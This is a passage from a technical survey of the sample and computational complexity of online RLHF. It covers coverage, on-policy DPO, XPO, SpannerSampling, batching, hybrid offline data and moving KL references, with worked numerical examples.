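The theorem also requires more than a developer needs, because the first batch has to estimate the reward of every response π0 could give, however bad or rare. In the two-response example from the section on deliberate exploration, π0 gives the good response with probability exp(−η/8). At η = 100, D² is about 67,000 and η²D² is about 670 million, although the learner would see the good response after about 270,000 draws. Later theorems, including the one in the next part, require coverage of only the best policy.

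When Zhao and colleagues assume a bound C on the KL-ball ratio instead of D², their guarantee for the same algorithm becomes C · η/ε, times e^B and logarithmic factors. The coverage constant again multiplies the rest of the bound, and they leave open whether this is necessary.

A small simulation compares the two-batch algorithm with sampling only from π0, using the same total number of comparisons. Each prompt is a random direction in ten dimensions, and π0 gives each of five responses 20% of the time. Over ten runs, the second batch greatly reduces the gap. The experiment shows the benefit of sampling near the best policy when π0 has excellent coverage, but not how the algorithm behaves when π0 rarely gives good responses.

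### Coverage that improves during training

D² and the ratios measure coverage by π0, which never changes. An online learner soon samples from other policies, which may cover the best responses much better than π0 does. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, build a proof on this observation, which they call the coverage improvement principle.

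They analyze on-policy DPO without any exploration bonus. In each round the learner draws n pairs of responses from the current policy, has them labelled, and minimizes the DPO loss on that batch alone, always with π0 as the reference. The policies have the form

π_θ(a|x) ∝ π0(a|x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, a)⟩),

where θ has length at most L. These weights include the factor η, so L is about η times the reward range. The target is the best policy, whose weights are θ\*.

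One policy covers another with coefficient C if, in every direction of feature space, the second policy's responses have at most C times the variance of the first policy's. Let C(r) be the smallest coefficient with which every policy within distance r of θ\* covers the target. Then C(0) = 1, and C(r) is at most e^(2r). A policy that moves toward the target therefore gets a better guarantee on its next batch.

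Kim and colleagues prove that if the current weights are within r of θ\*, then after the next batch they are within r′, where

r′² = K · C(r)/n

and K collects the constants, the dimension and a logarithm. The table follows this recursion from a distance of 5, using e^(2r) for C(r) and a batch large enough to bring the distance down to 2 in the first round.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
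|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22,000 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 55 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 1.03 | 0.014 |

By the fourth round, coverage is nearly perfect and only the noise in the labels limits accuracy. If a learner drew all four batches from π0, its coefficient would stay at 22,000, and the same formula would give a distance of 1.0. It would need about 21,000 batches to reach 0.014.

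The batch has to be large enough for the process to start. With batches a tenth of the size, the formula gives a distance of 6.3 after the first round, which is larger than the starting distance, and the proof gives no guarantee.

In the theorem, the squared distance falls by a constant factor in every round until it reaches a floor of order L²/n, provided n exceeds a threshold proportional to C(L). The squared distance also bounds KL(π‖π\*), which is η times the gap. When the reward range is bounded by a constant, reaching a distance ε takes about log(L/ε) rounds, and the total number of comparisons is of order

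max(L²/ε², C(L) · log(L/ε)).

The lower bound applies to every learner whose comparisons all come from π0. The hard problem has one prompt and d responses, each with its own feature. The target policy gives all d responses roughly equal probability, but π0 almost always gives the same one. After n comparisons, the expected KL(π\*‖π̂) of the learned policy π̂ is at least of order min(C(L)/n, 1/d²), so reaching a distance of ε takes on the order of C(L)/ε² comparisons. For L = 10, C(L) = 22,000 and ε = 0.1, this is 2.2 million, compared with about 100,000 for on-policy DPO.

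Coverage multiplies the number of samples needed here because most samples from π0 carry no information about the target. In the lower-bound construction of *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026), which concerns observed rewards, the responses whose rewards the learner has to tell apart receive only a fraction 1/C of the samples, so the learner needs C times as much data.

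Both results of Kim and colleagues depend on a worst case, and the guarantee for on-policy DPO has large constants. With ten features, B = 1, δ = 0.05 and even a perfect coverage coefficient of 1, the one-step bound requires about 25 million comparisons per round. Kim and colleagues also assume that the target's responses vary by at least λ in every direction of feature space, and the required batch grows like 1/λ. A weak penalty makes the best policy nearly deterministic, which shrinks λ. In the three-response example at η = 10, where the best policy gives the first response 0.06% of the time, λ is below 0.001. The theorem therefore explains why on-policy data become more informative, but a developer cannot use it to choose a batch size.

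### When π0 rarely gives a good response

Improvement during training does not remove the initial disadvantage of poor coverage. As in the two-response example, a learner learns nothing about a good response until it samples it. In the bound of Kim and colleagues, this appears as the requirement that the first batch exceed the threshold set by C(L).

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) relates the amount of feedback online DPO needs to coverage. Let C\* be the largest ratio, over all responses, of the best policy's probability to π0's. In the worst case, the learner needs feedback on at least about min(C\*, e^(ηB)) responses before it reaches even a moderate gap. The KL penalty keeps C\* at or below e^(ηB) because the best policy is a Gibbs policy, but at η = 50 and B = 1 that limit is about 5 × 10^21.

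XPO avoids needing this extra feedback by exploring deliberately, but Foster and colleagues prove that poor coverage still requires drawing many samples from the model. The next section discusses this computational burden.

Kim and colleagues instead draw half of every batch from a fixed exploratory distribution computed before training. They choose this distribution by optimal experimental design, so that its comparisons constrain the reward in every direction of feature space. For a bounded reward range and small ε, two rounds with batches of order d·L²/ε² then suffice, with no dependence on C(L) or λ. However, computing the distribution requires an optimization over all responses for each prompt, and the learner has to produce the selected responses. With 10^470 possible responses, that would require a shortcut that their theorem does not provide.

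### Evidence about real base models

If real reference models already give good responses fairly often, much of the worst case does not arise. Most of the evidence that they do comes from sampling several answers. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from π0 and keeps the one a reward model scores highest, is competitive with well-tuned reinforcement learning on open-ended conversation. They also cite reports that π0 can solve most problems in mathematics tests given several attempts. Foster and colleagues cite three further papers from 2024 for the claim that pre-trained models cover tasks of interest well.

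*The Coverage Principle* (2025) defines coverage as the probability that a model gives a high-quality response, and argues on theoretical grounds that coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-n sampling to work. According to the paper, pre-training by next-word prediction implicitly improves coverage, even though the usual pre-training loss can be a poor predictor of later performance.

This evidence is relevant to C\*. Suppose answers are either right, with reward 1, or wrong, with reward 0, and π0 is right with probability p. The best policy multiplies the probability of each right answer by e^η/(p·e^η + 1 − p), which is below 1/p. At η = 10, this factor is about 100 for a problem that π0 solves once in a hundred attempts. For a problem it solves once in a million attempts, the factor is about 21,600, close to the limit of e^η ≈ 22,000.

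C\* is the largest ratio over all prompts, whereas a test score is an average over them. A model that solves most problems within a few attempts may still have almost no coverage of the rest, which are the problems where training can help most. Best-of-n results do not measure D² either, because a model can give many correct answers that all resemble one another, and comparing these reveals little about how people would judge a different kind of answer.

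## What the proofs assume about computation

The theorems in the last four sections are about the number of comparisons and put no limit on computation. In each round the learner finds the reward function that best fits the labels, then samples from the corresponding Gibbs policy. The proofs assume that it does both exactly, which is hard with a neural network and 10^470 possible responses.

### Fitting the reward

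For linear rewards, the maximum-likelihood step is easy because the log-likelihood is a concave function of the d weights, so gradient ascent reaches the global maximum. For a neural network, the log-likelihood is not concave in the weights, and a developer cannot check how close training came to the best fit. Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, a study of reinforcement learning outside RLHF, note that only the simplest supervised learning problems have provably efficient solutions. Theorists who assume a fitting oracle rely on the experience that gradient descent usually finds good fits.

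The proofs need a very good fit because they assume that the fitted reward explains the labels at least as well as the true one. If its total log-likelihood falls short of the true reward's by Δ, the usual argument still works, but the term log(N/δ) in the error bound grows by roughly Δ. For N = 1,000,000 candidate reward functions and δ = 0.05, log(N/δ) is about 17, so a shortfall of 17 about doubles the bound. Over a million comparisons, that shortfall is 0.000017 per comparison, far too small to notice in a training curve. A large network may well explain the labels better than the true reward does, which removes the shortfall, but its log N is also much larger.

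Rohatgi and Foster also distinguish an oracle that finds the best fit to any dataset from one that only has to learn from independent examples whose labels follow a function in the class. The second oracle's task can be much easier. Online RLHF does not quite fit that setting, because the learner chooses each new pair based on earlier labels.

Deliberate exploration adds searches. The exploring policy of Xiong and colleagues maximizes uncertainty over a set of policies, and computing the bonus in KL-UCB requires comparing all pairs of candidate reward functions for every response. Wu and colleagues cite lower computational overhead as an advantage of greedy sampling, which needs no confidence bounds but still needs the fit and the Gibbs policy.

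### Sampling from the Gibbs policy

Rejection sampling turns draws from π0 into exact draws from the Gibbs policy. Let R_max be the highest reward of any response to the prompt. The learner draws a response a from π0, keeps it with probability exp(−η(R_max − R(a))), and otherwise draws again. The probability of drawing and keeping response a is proportional to π0(a) · exp(ηR(a)), as in the Gibbs policy.

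Xiong and colleagues calculate the acceptance rate when the average response is one unit of reward below the best. At η = 10 the rate is e^(−10), or about one draw in 22,000. With 100 tokens per response, the model has to generate about 2.2 million tokens for each accepted sample. At η = 50 the same formula gives about one draw in 5 × 10^21.

This is the worst case for a given average, by Jensen's inequality. In the three-response example at η = 10, the average reward is 0.825 below the best, and the formula gives an acceptance rate of one draw in 3,800. The true rate is one in 19, because π0 gives the best response 5% of the time and the learner always accepts it. In general, if R is the true reward, the expected number of draws is exactly C\*, the largest ratio of the best policy's probability to π0's. Rejection sampling is therefore slow when π0 gives good responses too little probability.

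Trained models can end up very far from π0. Xiong and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2022 work, in which the KL divergence from the starting model could exceed 25. The largest probability ratio between the trained and starting models is at least the exponential of the KL, so reproducing such a policy by rejection sampling from π0 would take at least 72 billion draws per response on average.

To avoid this, Xiong and colleagues approach the target in stages. In their example, they replace the single jump from π0 to η = 10 with 11 stages that each raise η by 10/11. Each stage samples proposals from the previous stage's distribution and accepts e^(−10/11), or about 40%, of them.

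The saving comes from training the model after each stage until it can produce fresh samples from that stage's distribution. The learner then needs about 2.5 draws per accepted sample at each stage, or 27 over all stages. Without this training, filtering saves nothing, because the 11 acceptance rates still multiply to e^(−10) and a learner that passed draws from π0 through all 11 filters would keep one in 22,000.

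Training errors also carry over from one stage to the next. A filter multiplies the model's current probabilities by a function of the reward, so a response that the model gives 10% too rarely before a filter is still 10% too rare after it. If training makes the same error at all 11 stages, the response ends up with 31% of its proper weight.

### PPO, DPO and best-of-n in place of the oracle

"To simplify the analysis", Zhao and colleagues (2024) assume the exact Gibbs policy is available, and they give rejection sampling and iterative preference learning as practical approximations. By the identity from the first section, a policy π that approximates the Gibbs policy π_R loses KL(π‖π_R)/η. At η = 10, a KL of 1 nat (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) is a loss of 0.1.

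Developers cannot easily measure this shortfall. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) writes the divergence as the average of log(π/π0) − ηR over responses from π, plus log Z. A developer can estimate the average from the model's own samples, but estimating log Z from π0 can take on the order of C\* draws, because rare high-reward responses may dominate it. Developers can therefore compare two policies on the learned reward, but cannot tell how far the better one is from the optimum.

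Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, takes gradient steps to raise the average of R − (1/η) · log(π/π0). No theorem shows that PPO reaches the Gibbs policy when the policy is a neural network. Zhao and colleagues point out that the convergence proofs for regularized policy optimization assume exact or unbiased gradients, or a uniform bound on the error in estimated values. Training from samples does not normally satisfy either condition. Xiong and colleagues describe PPO as unstable and sensitive to its settings.

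DPO merges the two oracle steps into one optimization. Its exact minimizer over the Gibbs policies of a reward class is the Gibbs policy of the maximum-likelihood reward. However, the Gibbs formula applies to whole responses, while a language model generates them token by token. To match the formula, the model must weight each possible next token by the average of exp(ηR) over π0's completions of the response. Foster and colleagues show that a model in which only the last layer is trainable may have no weights that produce these probabilities, even if the reward is exactly linear in the model's features. More data does not remove the resulting error.

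Best-of-n sampling needs no training. Xiong and colleagues show that its KL divergence from the model it samples from is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is 1.2 nats for n = 8 and 3.2 for n = 64. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards, while the Gibbs policy also depends on their size, so n has to suit η. The table applies best-of-n to the three-response example with the true rewards.

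| Policy | KL from π0 | J at η = 2 | J at η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference π0 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Best-of-3 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Best-of-8 | 1.03 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Best-of-64 | 2.78 | −0.41 | 0.70 |
| Gibbs policy for that η | 0.25 or 2.79 | 0.28 | 0.70 |

At η = 10, best-of-64 is almost as good as the Gibbs policy. At η = 2, best-of-3 comes close, but best-of-8 scores worse than the untrained model. The right n also varies between prompts. If one response has reward 1, the rest have reward 0, and π0 gives the good one once in a thousand draws, best-of-64 gives it 6% of the time, compared with 96% for the Gibbs policy at η = 10.

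### Counting model calls separately from labels

Foster and colleagues count this hidden computation by tracking calls to the model separately from labels. The learner gets responses only through a sampling oracle, which takes a prompt and returns one response and its features. A weak oracle samples only from π0, and a strong one samples from the Gibbs policy for any reward weights the learner chooses. The learner directly observes noisy rewards that are linear in d features. If it observes comparisons instead, the number of labels in the guarantees grows by a factor of e^B.

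Deliberate exploration can remove C\* from the number of labels, as XPO does, but not from the number of calls. For a reward range of 1, Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm that works on all problems with coverage C\* or better must either collect labels on the order of the number of possible responses or make at least on the order of

min(e^(d/(2η²)), e^(η/2), C\*) calls,

even with the strong oracle.

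Their hard problem resembles the two-response example from the section on deliberate exploration, but the good response is hidden among many. Its feature vector points in an unknown direction in d dimensions, and all other responses have zero features and zero reward. A label on the good response would practically solve the problem, so the difficulty is finding that response.

An algorithm can find the hidden response by sampling repeatedly from π0, which takes about C\* calls, or by guessing a direction and sampling from its Gibbs policy. If the guess has an inner product below 1/η with the true direction, its Gibbs policy makes the hidden response at most e times as likely as π0 does. In high dimensions nearly all directions fall below this threshold, and the fraction that reach it is at most about e^(−d/(2η²)). Once d exceeds η³, guessing no longer weakens the bound.

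At η = 10 the bound is at most of order e^5, or about 150 calls, which is negligible. At η = 50 it can reach 7 × 10^10 calls. The bound shrinks as C\* shrinks, so a π0 that gives good responses reasonably often avoids such large numbers of calls even when the penalty is weak.

### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that uses only the weak oracle. The number of calls it makes is polynomial in C\*, and the number of labels it needs does not depend on C\*.

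The first phase looks for a small set of informative pairs, called a spanner. For each prompt, the learner repeatedly draws two responses from π0 and computes the pair's elliptical uncertainty, described in the section on deliberate exploration. If the uncertainty is below a threshold ν, it discards the pair without asking for labels. At the first pair above ν, it obtains both rewards, updates the matrix Σ and moves on to the next prompt. As in that section, only a limited number of pairs can exceed the threshold, so drawing more responses doesn't raise the limit on labels.

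Extra draws improve coverage of the best policy. After this phase, the chance that a response from π\*, paired with one from π0, is still uncertain is at most of order

(a polynomial in d and 1/ν)/(number of prompts) + C\*/(draws per prompt).

If C\* is 100, taking 10,000 draws per prompt makes the second term 1%.

In the second phase, the learner repeats the following steps:

1. Fit the reward weights by least squares to all the rewards observed so far.
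2. Take a new prompt and draw an opponent response from π0.
3. Draw another response from π0 reweighted by exp(η × its predicted reward advantage over the opponent), with the advantage set to zero if the pair's uncertainty exceeds ν.
4. Observe both rewards and add them to the data.

Setting the advantage of uncertain responses to zero is the opposite of optimism, which would boost them. This does little harm because the first phase has already made most of the best policy's responses certain. The threshold ν is set so that the predicted reward difference is within 1/η of the truth wherever uncertainty is below ν. The two-batch algorithm of Zhao and colleagues needed the same accuracy from its first batch. Without the cutoff, a badly estimated reward could favor responses that π0 almost never gives, and rejection sampling would then take far more than C\* draws.

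The sampler in step 3 does not need to know the highest reward. It estimates the normalizer from one set of draws from π0, then accepts or rejects draws from a second set. If it rejects them all, it returns a fresh draw from π0. Foster and colleagues use 4M · log(4/δ) draws in each set, where M = 8e²C\* and δ is one over the number of rounds. With C\* = 100 and 1,000 rounds, estimating the normalizer alone takes about 196,000 draws for each response the learner labels this way.

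The theorem gives a gap of ε with a number of labels of order

B²η · d²/min(ε, 1/η),

and a number of calls of order C\* · B²η² times the square of the number of labels, up to logarithms. For small ε the labels grow like 1/ε, the fast rate from the section on logarithmic regret. For d = 10, η = 10, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the formulas give 100,000 labels and, with C\* = 100, 10^14 calls. Polynomial cost in this sense is still far too expensive. The algorithm also needs to know C\* in advance, at least roughly.

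SpannerSampling also requires extra computation after training, because it returns a procedure for sampling from π0 rather than a language model with new weights. The procedure rejects most of its draws, so each answer to a user takes on the order of C\* calls to π0.

C\* can be very large partly because it compares the probabilities of whole responses. If the best policy is twice as likely as π0 to produce each piece of a 100-piece response, C\* is 2^100. Foster and colleagues therefore give a second algorithm that learns piece by piece, starting from the end of the response. The number of calls it makes depends on the largest ratio for a single piece, which is 2 here. It requires the best policy to have the piece-by-piece form, which linear rewards do not guarantee. Foster and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because its other polynomial factors are much worse.

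### Why changing the training loss is not enough

Online DPO and XPO do any exploration as part of training, unlike SpannerSampling. The table compares the three algorithms for linear rewards, assuming the learner observes rewards instead of comparisons, and omits logarithmic factors.

| Method | Labels | Model calls | Policy or reward update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | At least about min(C\*, e^(ηB)) in the worst case | Same as labels | Least squares, efficient |
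| XPO | d²/ε², whatever C\* is | No polynomial bound known | Nonconvex, no efficient method known |
| SpannerSampling | B²ηd²/min(ε, 1/η), whatever C\* is | C\* · B²η² · labels² | Least squares, efficient |

Online DPO uses each call to obtain a label, so poor coverage increases the number of calls and labels it needs. XPO also draws only two responses per round to label, but this count excludes the computation needed to minimize its loss. DPO subtracts the log-probabilities of two responses to the same prompt, so the normalizer Z cancels, but the XPO bonus contains the log-probability of a single response, so Z remains. Computing Z requires a sum over all responses, and −log Z is concave in the weights, so a minimizer can get stuck in a local minimum.

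Foster and colleagues prove that a better loss cannot solve this problem in general, assuming the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture in complexity theory. Their result covers algorithms that label only responses drawn from the Gibbs policies of candidate weights, including online DPO, XPO and VPO. No such algorithm can have both a number of labels polynomial in d, η, 1/ε and 1/δ and a running time polynomial in d, e^η, 1/ε and 1/δ. C\* is at most e^η when the reward range is 1, so good coverage does not make these algorithms efficient. SpannerSampling achieves both bounds.

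The proof encodes a hard logic problem in the features. Each response corresponds to a clause, and the true reward weights encode an assignment of true and false that satisfies as many clauses as possible. Every Gibbs policy in the class almost always gives an uninformative response unless its own weights encode an assignment that satisfies many clauses. The learner therefore has to solve the logic problem before it can choose a policy that gives informative responses. SpannerSampling avoids this by drawing many responses from π0 and deciding afterwards which ones to label.

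If the conjecture holds, this result rules out a general proof that XPO is efficient for linear rewards. But it concerns worst-case features, so gradient descent may still find a good enough minimum with the features of a real language model.

KL-UCB (Zhao et al., 2025) also achieves the fast rate for labels, but Foster et al. note that it is not computationally efficient in their framework.

### Results that survive an approximate oracle

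Foster and colleagues prove their guarantee for the policies their rejection sampler actually produces, including in rounds where it fails to accept a sample. The theorems of Xiong and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues assume the exact Gibbs policy, so they do not cover a model trained with PPO, DPO or best-of-n.

A bound on the final policy can be extended fairly easily to a model that only approximates the Gibbs policy. If the Gibbs policy of the learned reward has a gap of g and the developer's model is within κ nats of it, the identities for J give the model a gap of at most about (√g + √(κ/η))² when both errors are small. This is at most 2g + 2κ/η. For example, if η = 10 and the Gibbs policy has a gap of 0.01, a model within 0.1 nats of it has a gap of at most about 0.04. The sample complexity therefore keeps its dependence on ε as long as κ is of order ηε or less.

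Logarithmic regret is more sensitive to error. If every round leaves an error of 0.01 nats at η = 10, regret can grow by about 0.001 per round, which is linear in T. To keep the logarithmic rate, the error has to shrink roughly like 1/t, so the developer would have to train the model more and more precisely without being able to measure its distance from the target.

Approximate sampling also affects which labels the learner gets. If a model never gives a response to which the Gibbs policy assigns 5% probability, it can still be within 0.05 nats of that policy, which lowers J by only 0.005 at η = 10. But the model does not produce that response for labelling, so the learner cannot correct a mistaken reward estimate for it. The proofs for greedy sampling rule this out with the e^η limit on Gibbs policies. Rejection sampling approximately preserves this limit, but a small KL divergence does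 not guarantee it. In the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, π0 still supplies the second response of every duel, which gives some protection. In Kang's version, both responses come from the current model, so a response the model has dropped never appears in a duel again.

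## Proofs about batches, old data and a moving reference

Most of the algorithms so far start with no data, update the policy often, and measure distance from the same reference π0. Developers collect comparisons in a few large batches, often add them to a dataset they already have, and sometimes replace the reference with their latest model. There are theorems about each of these practices, but few cover all three together.

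### How many updates the theorems need

The exploring algorithm of Xiong and colleagues needs T iterations, where T > d log T. That is 36 iterations for d = 10 and 648 for d = 100, which would take over twelve years at one update a week. Four iterations are enough only for d up to 2. The two-batch method of Zhao and colleagues fits the reward twice for any d, but needs a π0 that covers the responses well. The greedy learner of Wu and colleagues refits after every comparison.

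Theorists had already studied batches in ordinary bandits, without a KL penalty. According to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), about log log T batches suffice for regret of order √T in multi-armed and linear bandits. *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* (2020) gives a schedule in which batch i ends at round T^(1−2^(−i)) and the last batch ends at T. With a million rounds and base-2 logarithms, this schedule has five batches, ending after about 1,000, 32,000, 178,000, 422,000 and 1 million rounds.

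The batches grow because a policy fitted to more data can be used for longer without adding too much regret. Without a penalty, a policy fitted to n labels has a gap of about 1/√n, so a batch adds regret of roughly its length divided by √n. Under this schedule, each batch adds at most about √T = 1,000.

This result assumes that prompts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, as does the theory of online RLHF. *Sequential Batch Learning in Finite-Action Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) proves that if an adversary picks the prompts, a constant number of batches gives regret that grows linearly in T. Matching the fully online rate then takes about √(dT) batches, or 10,000 for d = 100 and a million rounds. A learner that can use the data to decide when to update needs fewer. *Almost Optimal Batch-Regret Tradeoff for Batch Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) puts the optimal number of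 policy switches at about d·log T, or 1,400 in this case. Users are not adversaries, but they change what they ask when a new model comes out, so the log log T result is optimistic in practice.

With the KL penalty, infrequent updates add little regret for a different reason. Wang and colleagues prove a regret bound for greedy sampling of order η·e^(2η)·log T·log(NT/δ), which does not contain the eluder dimension. Their proof bounds the squared reward error after t observations by about e^(2η)/t, because the learner uses only Gibbs policies, and any two of these give a response probabilities within a fixed factor of each other. They refit in every round, but the proof also works with fewer refits. If the learner refits only when its data have doubled, the current policy was always fitted to at least half the data, so the error bound at most doubles. A million comparisons then require about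 20 updates.

With only B updates, this bound is smallest when the data grows by a factor of T^(1/B) each time, and the regret then grows like B·T^(1/B) instead of log T. For a million comparisons and four batches, this is about 126 instead of 14, or nine times larger. With the same number of comparisons, T^(1/B) falls from 1,000 with two batches to 100 with three and 32 with four. *Batched Dueling Bandits* (2022) finds the same factor T^(1/B) for K options without prompts or a penalty, and gives a lower bound that contains T^(1/B)/B².

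| Result | Updates for a million comparisons, d = 100 | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Two-batch method | 2 | π0 covers all responses well |
| Batched linear bandits | 5 | Random prompts, no penalty |
| Greedy sampling, refitting at each doubling | about 20 | Small η, because of e^(2η) |
| Exploring algorithm of Xiong and colleagues | about 650 | Linear reward, no coverage needed |
| Batched linear bandits, adversarial prompts | about 10,000 | No assumption about prompts |
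| Greedy sampling as published | 1 million | Small η |

Regret matters less to a team that pays annotators and releases only the last model. The greedy bound on the final gap depends only on the total number of labels and is the same for one batch as for a million, so it does not justify updating the model between batches. The coverage proofs do, because a second batch removes the coverage coefficient from the accuracy term, and in the recursion of Kim and colleagues, coverage was nearly perfect by the fourth round. A team that can run three or four batches should therefore do reasonably well if π0 sometimes gives good responses. If it does not, the only theorem that would help needs hundreds of updates, unless older data cover the good responses that π0 misses.

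### Starting from old comparisons

In the hybrid algorithm of Xiong and colleagues, the learner fits the reward to old and new labels together and draws the first response from its Gibbs policy. The second response comes from a policy π_ref, usually π0, so the learner does not search for an informative opponent. The old dataset must supply the information that such a search would provide, and the theorem gives a condition on how informative the dataset must be.

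Let Σ_off be the matrix Σ from the section on deliberate exploration, computed on the old pairs, and let n be the number of new comparisons. The partial-coverage assumption is that for some α between 0 and 1 and some constant C_cov,

n^(1−α) · ‖E[φ(x, π\*) − φ(x, π_ref)]‖ ≤ C_cov, with the norm taken in Σ_off⁻¹.

The norm measures the uncertainty that remains, after the old data, about how much better the best policy is than π_ref. The old pairs need to be informative only about this average difference. Suppose there are two features, and the best policy's responses exceed those of π_ref on average by 0.3 in the first and 0.1 in the second. If the old data hold 10,000 pairs that differ by one unit in the first feature and 100 that differ by one unit in the second, the uncertainty is √(0.09/10,000 + 0.01/100) = 0.0104, nearly all of it from the second feature.

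The factor n^(1−α) links the size of the old dataset to that of the new one. In the example, C_cov is 1.04 with 10,000 new comparisons and α = 1/2. Because the uncertainty shrinks like one over the square root of the number of old pairs, an old dataset a hundred times smaller would raise C_cov to 10.4. Xiong and colleagues show that α is about 1/2 when the two datasets are of similar size, which they consider realistic because the Llama 2 team had about as many old comparisons as new ones.

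Under these conditions, at least one of the main policies has a gap of at most about

√(d/(γ²m)) + β·(uncertainty on old and new data together),

where m is the batch size, γ the slope of the logistic curve at the reward range, and β about √d/γ up to logarithms. The assumption caps the second term at β·C_cov/n^(1−α). The number of iterations is again about d·log d. Reaching a gap of ε through the first term alone takes batches of d/(γ²ε²), and so about d²/(γ²ε²) new comparisons in total. This is the order that the exploring algorithm needs with no old data at all. The theorem saves the learner a hard computation, but it does not show that old data save labels.

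Xiong and colleagues argue qualitatively that new data help even when the old data are good. As the main policy approaches π\*, its duels against π_ref measure exactly the difference in the formula. The cap above does not include that contribution.

### Hybrid Preference Optimization

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, object that this assumption requires old data that already cover the best policy, and that the theorem does not compare hybrid learning with its alternatives. Their algorithm, HPO, adds old data to XPO. In each round the learner:

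1. Draws one response from the current policy and one from a sampling policy, and has the pair labelled.
2. Draws k pairs at random, with replacement, from the old dataset.
3. Minimizes the DPO loss on all new pairs and the k old ones, plus XPO's optimism term on t + k responses from the sampling policy, where t is the round.

Setting k = 0 gives XPO. After T rounds, the gap of the best policy found is at most of order

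(V + B) · e^(2B) · √((1 + k/T) · S/T), up to logarithms.

V bounds the reward difference from π0 that any candidate policy can imply. S is the analogue of the eluder dimension. It sums over rounds how wrong the current policy's implied rewards can still be on fresh responses, relative to its errors on the comparisons already in the data. Old pairs add to the errors in the denominator and so reduce S, but too many old pairs loosen the bound through the factor 1 + k/T. Bose and colleagues therefore choose k of order T.

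For linear rewards, S falls from about d to about d_hyb, the number of directions in feature space that the old data leave almost unexplored. The gap is then of order B·e^(2B)·√(d·d_hyb/T). Bose and colleagues also prove worst-case lower bounds of order √(d²/n) for any learner with only n old comparisons and √(d²/T) for any learner with only T new ones. With 100 features, 10 unexplored directions and a gap of ε = 0.1, these formulas give 100,000 new comparisons for the hybrid learner and a million comparisons for each of the others, ignoring the reward factor. The old data may come from poor policies, as long as the features in them vary.

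Bose and colleagues conclude that HPO beats both lower bounds whenever d_hyb is clearly smaller than d. Their comparison leaves out the reward factor, which appears in HPO's guarantee but not in the lower bounds. The number of comparisons in the guarantee scales with the square of this factor, and its square is 55 at B = 1 and about 12,000 at B = 2. At B = 1, and with the constants in the lower bounds set to 1, the old data would have to cover all but one of 100 directions before HPO's guarantee fell below the purely online lower bound. XPO's upper bound contains the same factor, so HPO's saving of d/d_hyb over XPO stands.

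The lower bounds also hold only for some choice of η. With a fixed penalty and a small ε, the fast rate from the section on logarithmic regret applies, and the number of comparisons no longer has to grow like 1/ε². HPO has no proof of a fast rate.

Another gap is that the bound does not depend on the size of the old dataset. It uses coverage averaged over the old pairs, which the learner can resample without limit. Drawing the same 500 labels a million times cannot average out their noise, so the bound is credible only if the old dataset holds about as many pairs as the learner draws from it. In practice, this brings back the assumption of comparable size that Xiong and colleagues state explicitly. Both theorems also assume that the old labels follow the same preferences as the new ones, which may not be true of a public dataset labelled by other annotators under other instructions.

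The simulation uses 500 possible responses, 100 features from a fixed random network and 500 old pairs sampled from the reference policy. DPO and VPO do poorly when trained only on the old pairs. HPO starts from the same pairs and reaches a smaller gap than online DPO and online VPO at the same total number of comparisons. Because the old pairs come from the reference policy of the same synthetic problem, the experiment does not test the harder case of old data from elsewhere.

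Old data can be expert demonstrations instead of comparisons. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyzes a learner that imitates demonstrations and then improves through online preferences, which resembles supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF. The learner's regret bound for the online phase goes to zero as the number of demonstrations grows. This is plausible when the expert already behaves as the learner should. The experiments are on control tasks, not language models.

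### What happens when the reference moves

Suppose a developer penalizes each new model for its distance from the previous one, not from π0. With the true reward R, one round gives π_1 ∝ π0·exp(ηR). The next gives π_2 ∝ π_1·exp(ηR) = π0·exp(2ηR), and after K rounds

π_K ∝ π0 · exp(KηR).

This is the Gibbs policy for a fixed reference with Kη in place of η. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) identifies the procedure as mirror descent, an optimization method in which each step stays close to the last. Xiong and colleagues make the same point about policy-gradient theory. Penalizing each step does not limit the sum of the steps, so the reward estimates eventually dominate and the learner in effect maximizes reward without a penalty.

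The three-response example from the first section shows how quickly this happens at η = 2.

| Rounds | Equivalent η with fixed π0 | Probabilities of the three responses | KL from previous model | KL from π0 | J at η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.40, 0.39, 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.13, 0.35, 0.52 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.03, 0.19, 0.78 | 0.16 | 2.00 | −0.13 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.0006, 0.03, 0.97 | 0.02 | 2.79 | −0.41 |

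After two rounds, J is already below the untrained model's 0.175. A developer who monitors only the KL from the previous model would see small, shrinking steps and might think that training has settled near the reference.

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that iterated DPO with a reset reference moves closer to the optimal policy π\* in every round, measured by KL(π\*‖π_k). The proof requires π\* to earn at least as much reward as every iterate, so π\* cannot be the maximizer of J. In the example, the distance to the policy that always gives the third response falls from 3.00 to 1.56, 0.66 and 0.25 over three rounds. The distance to the maximizer of J is zero after one round and then grows.

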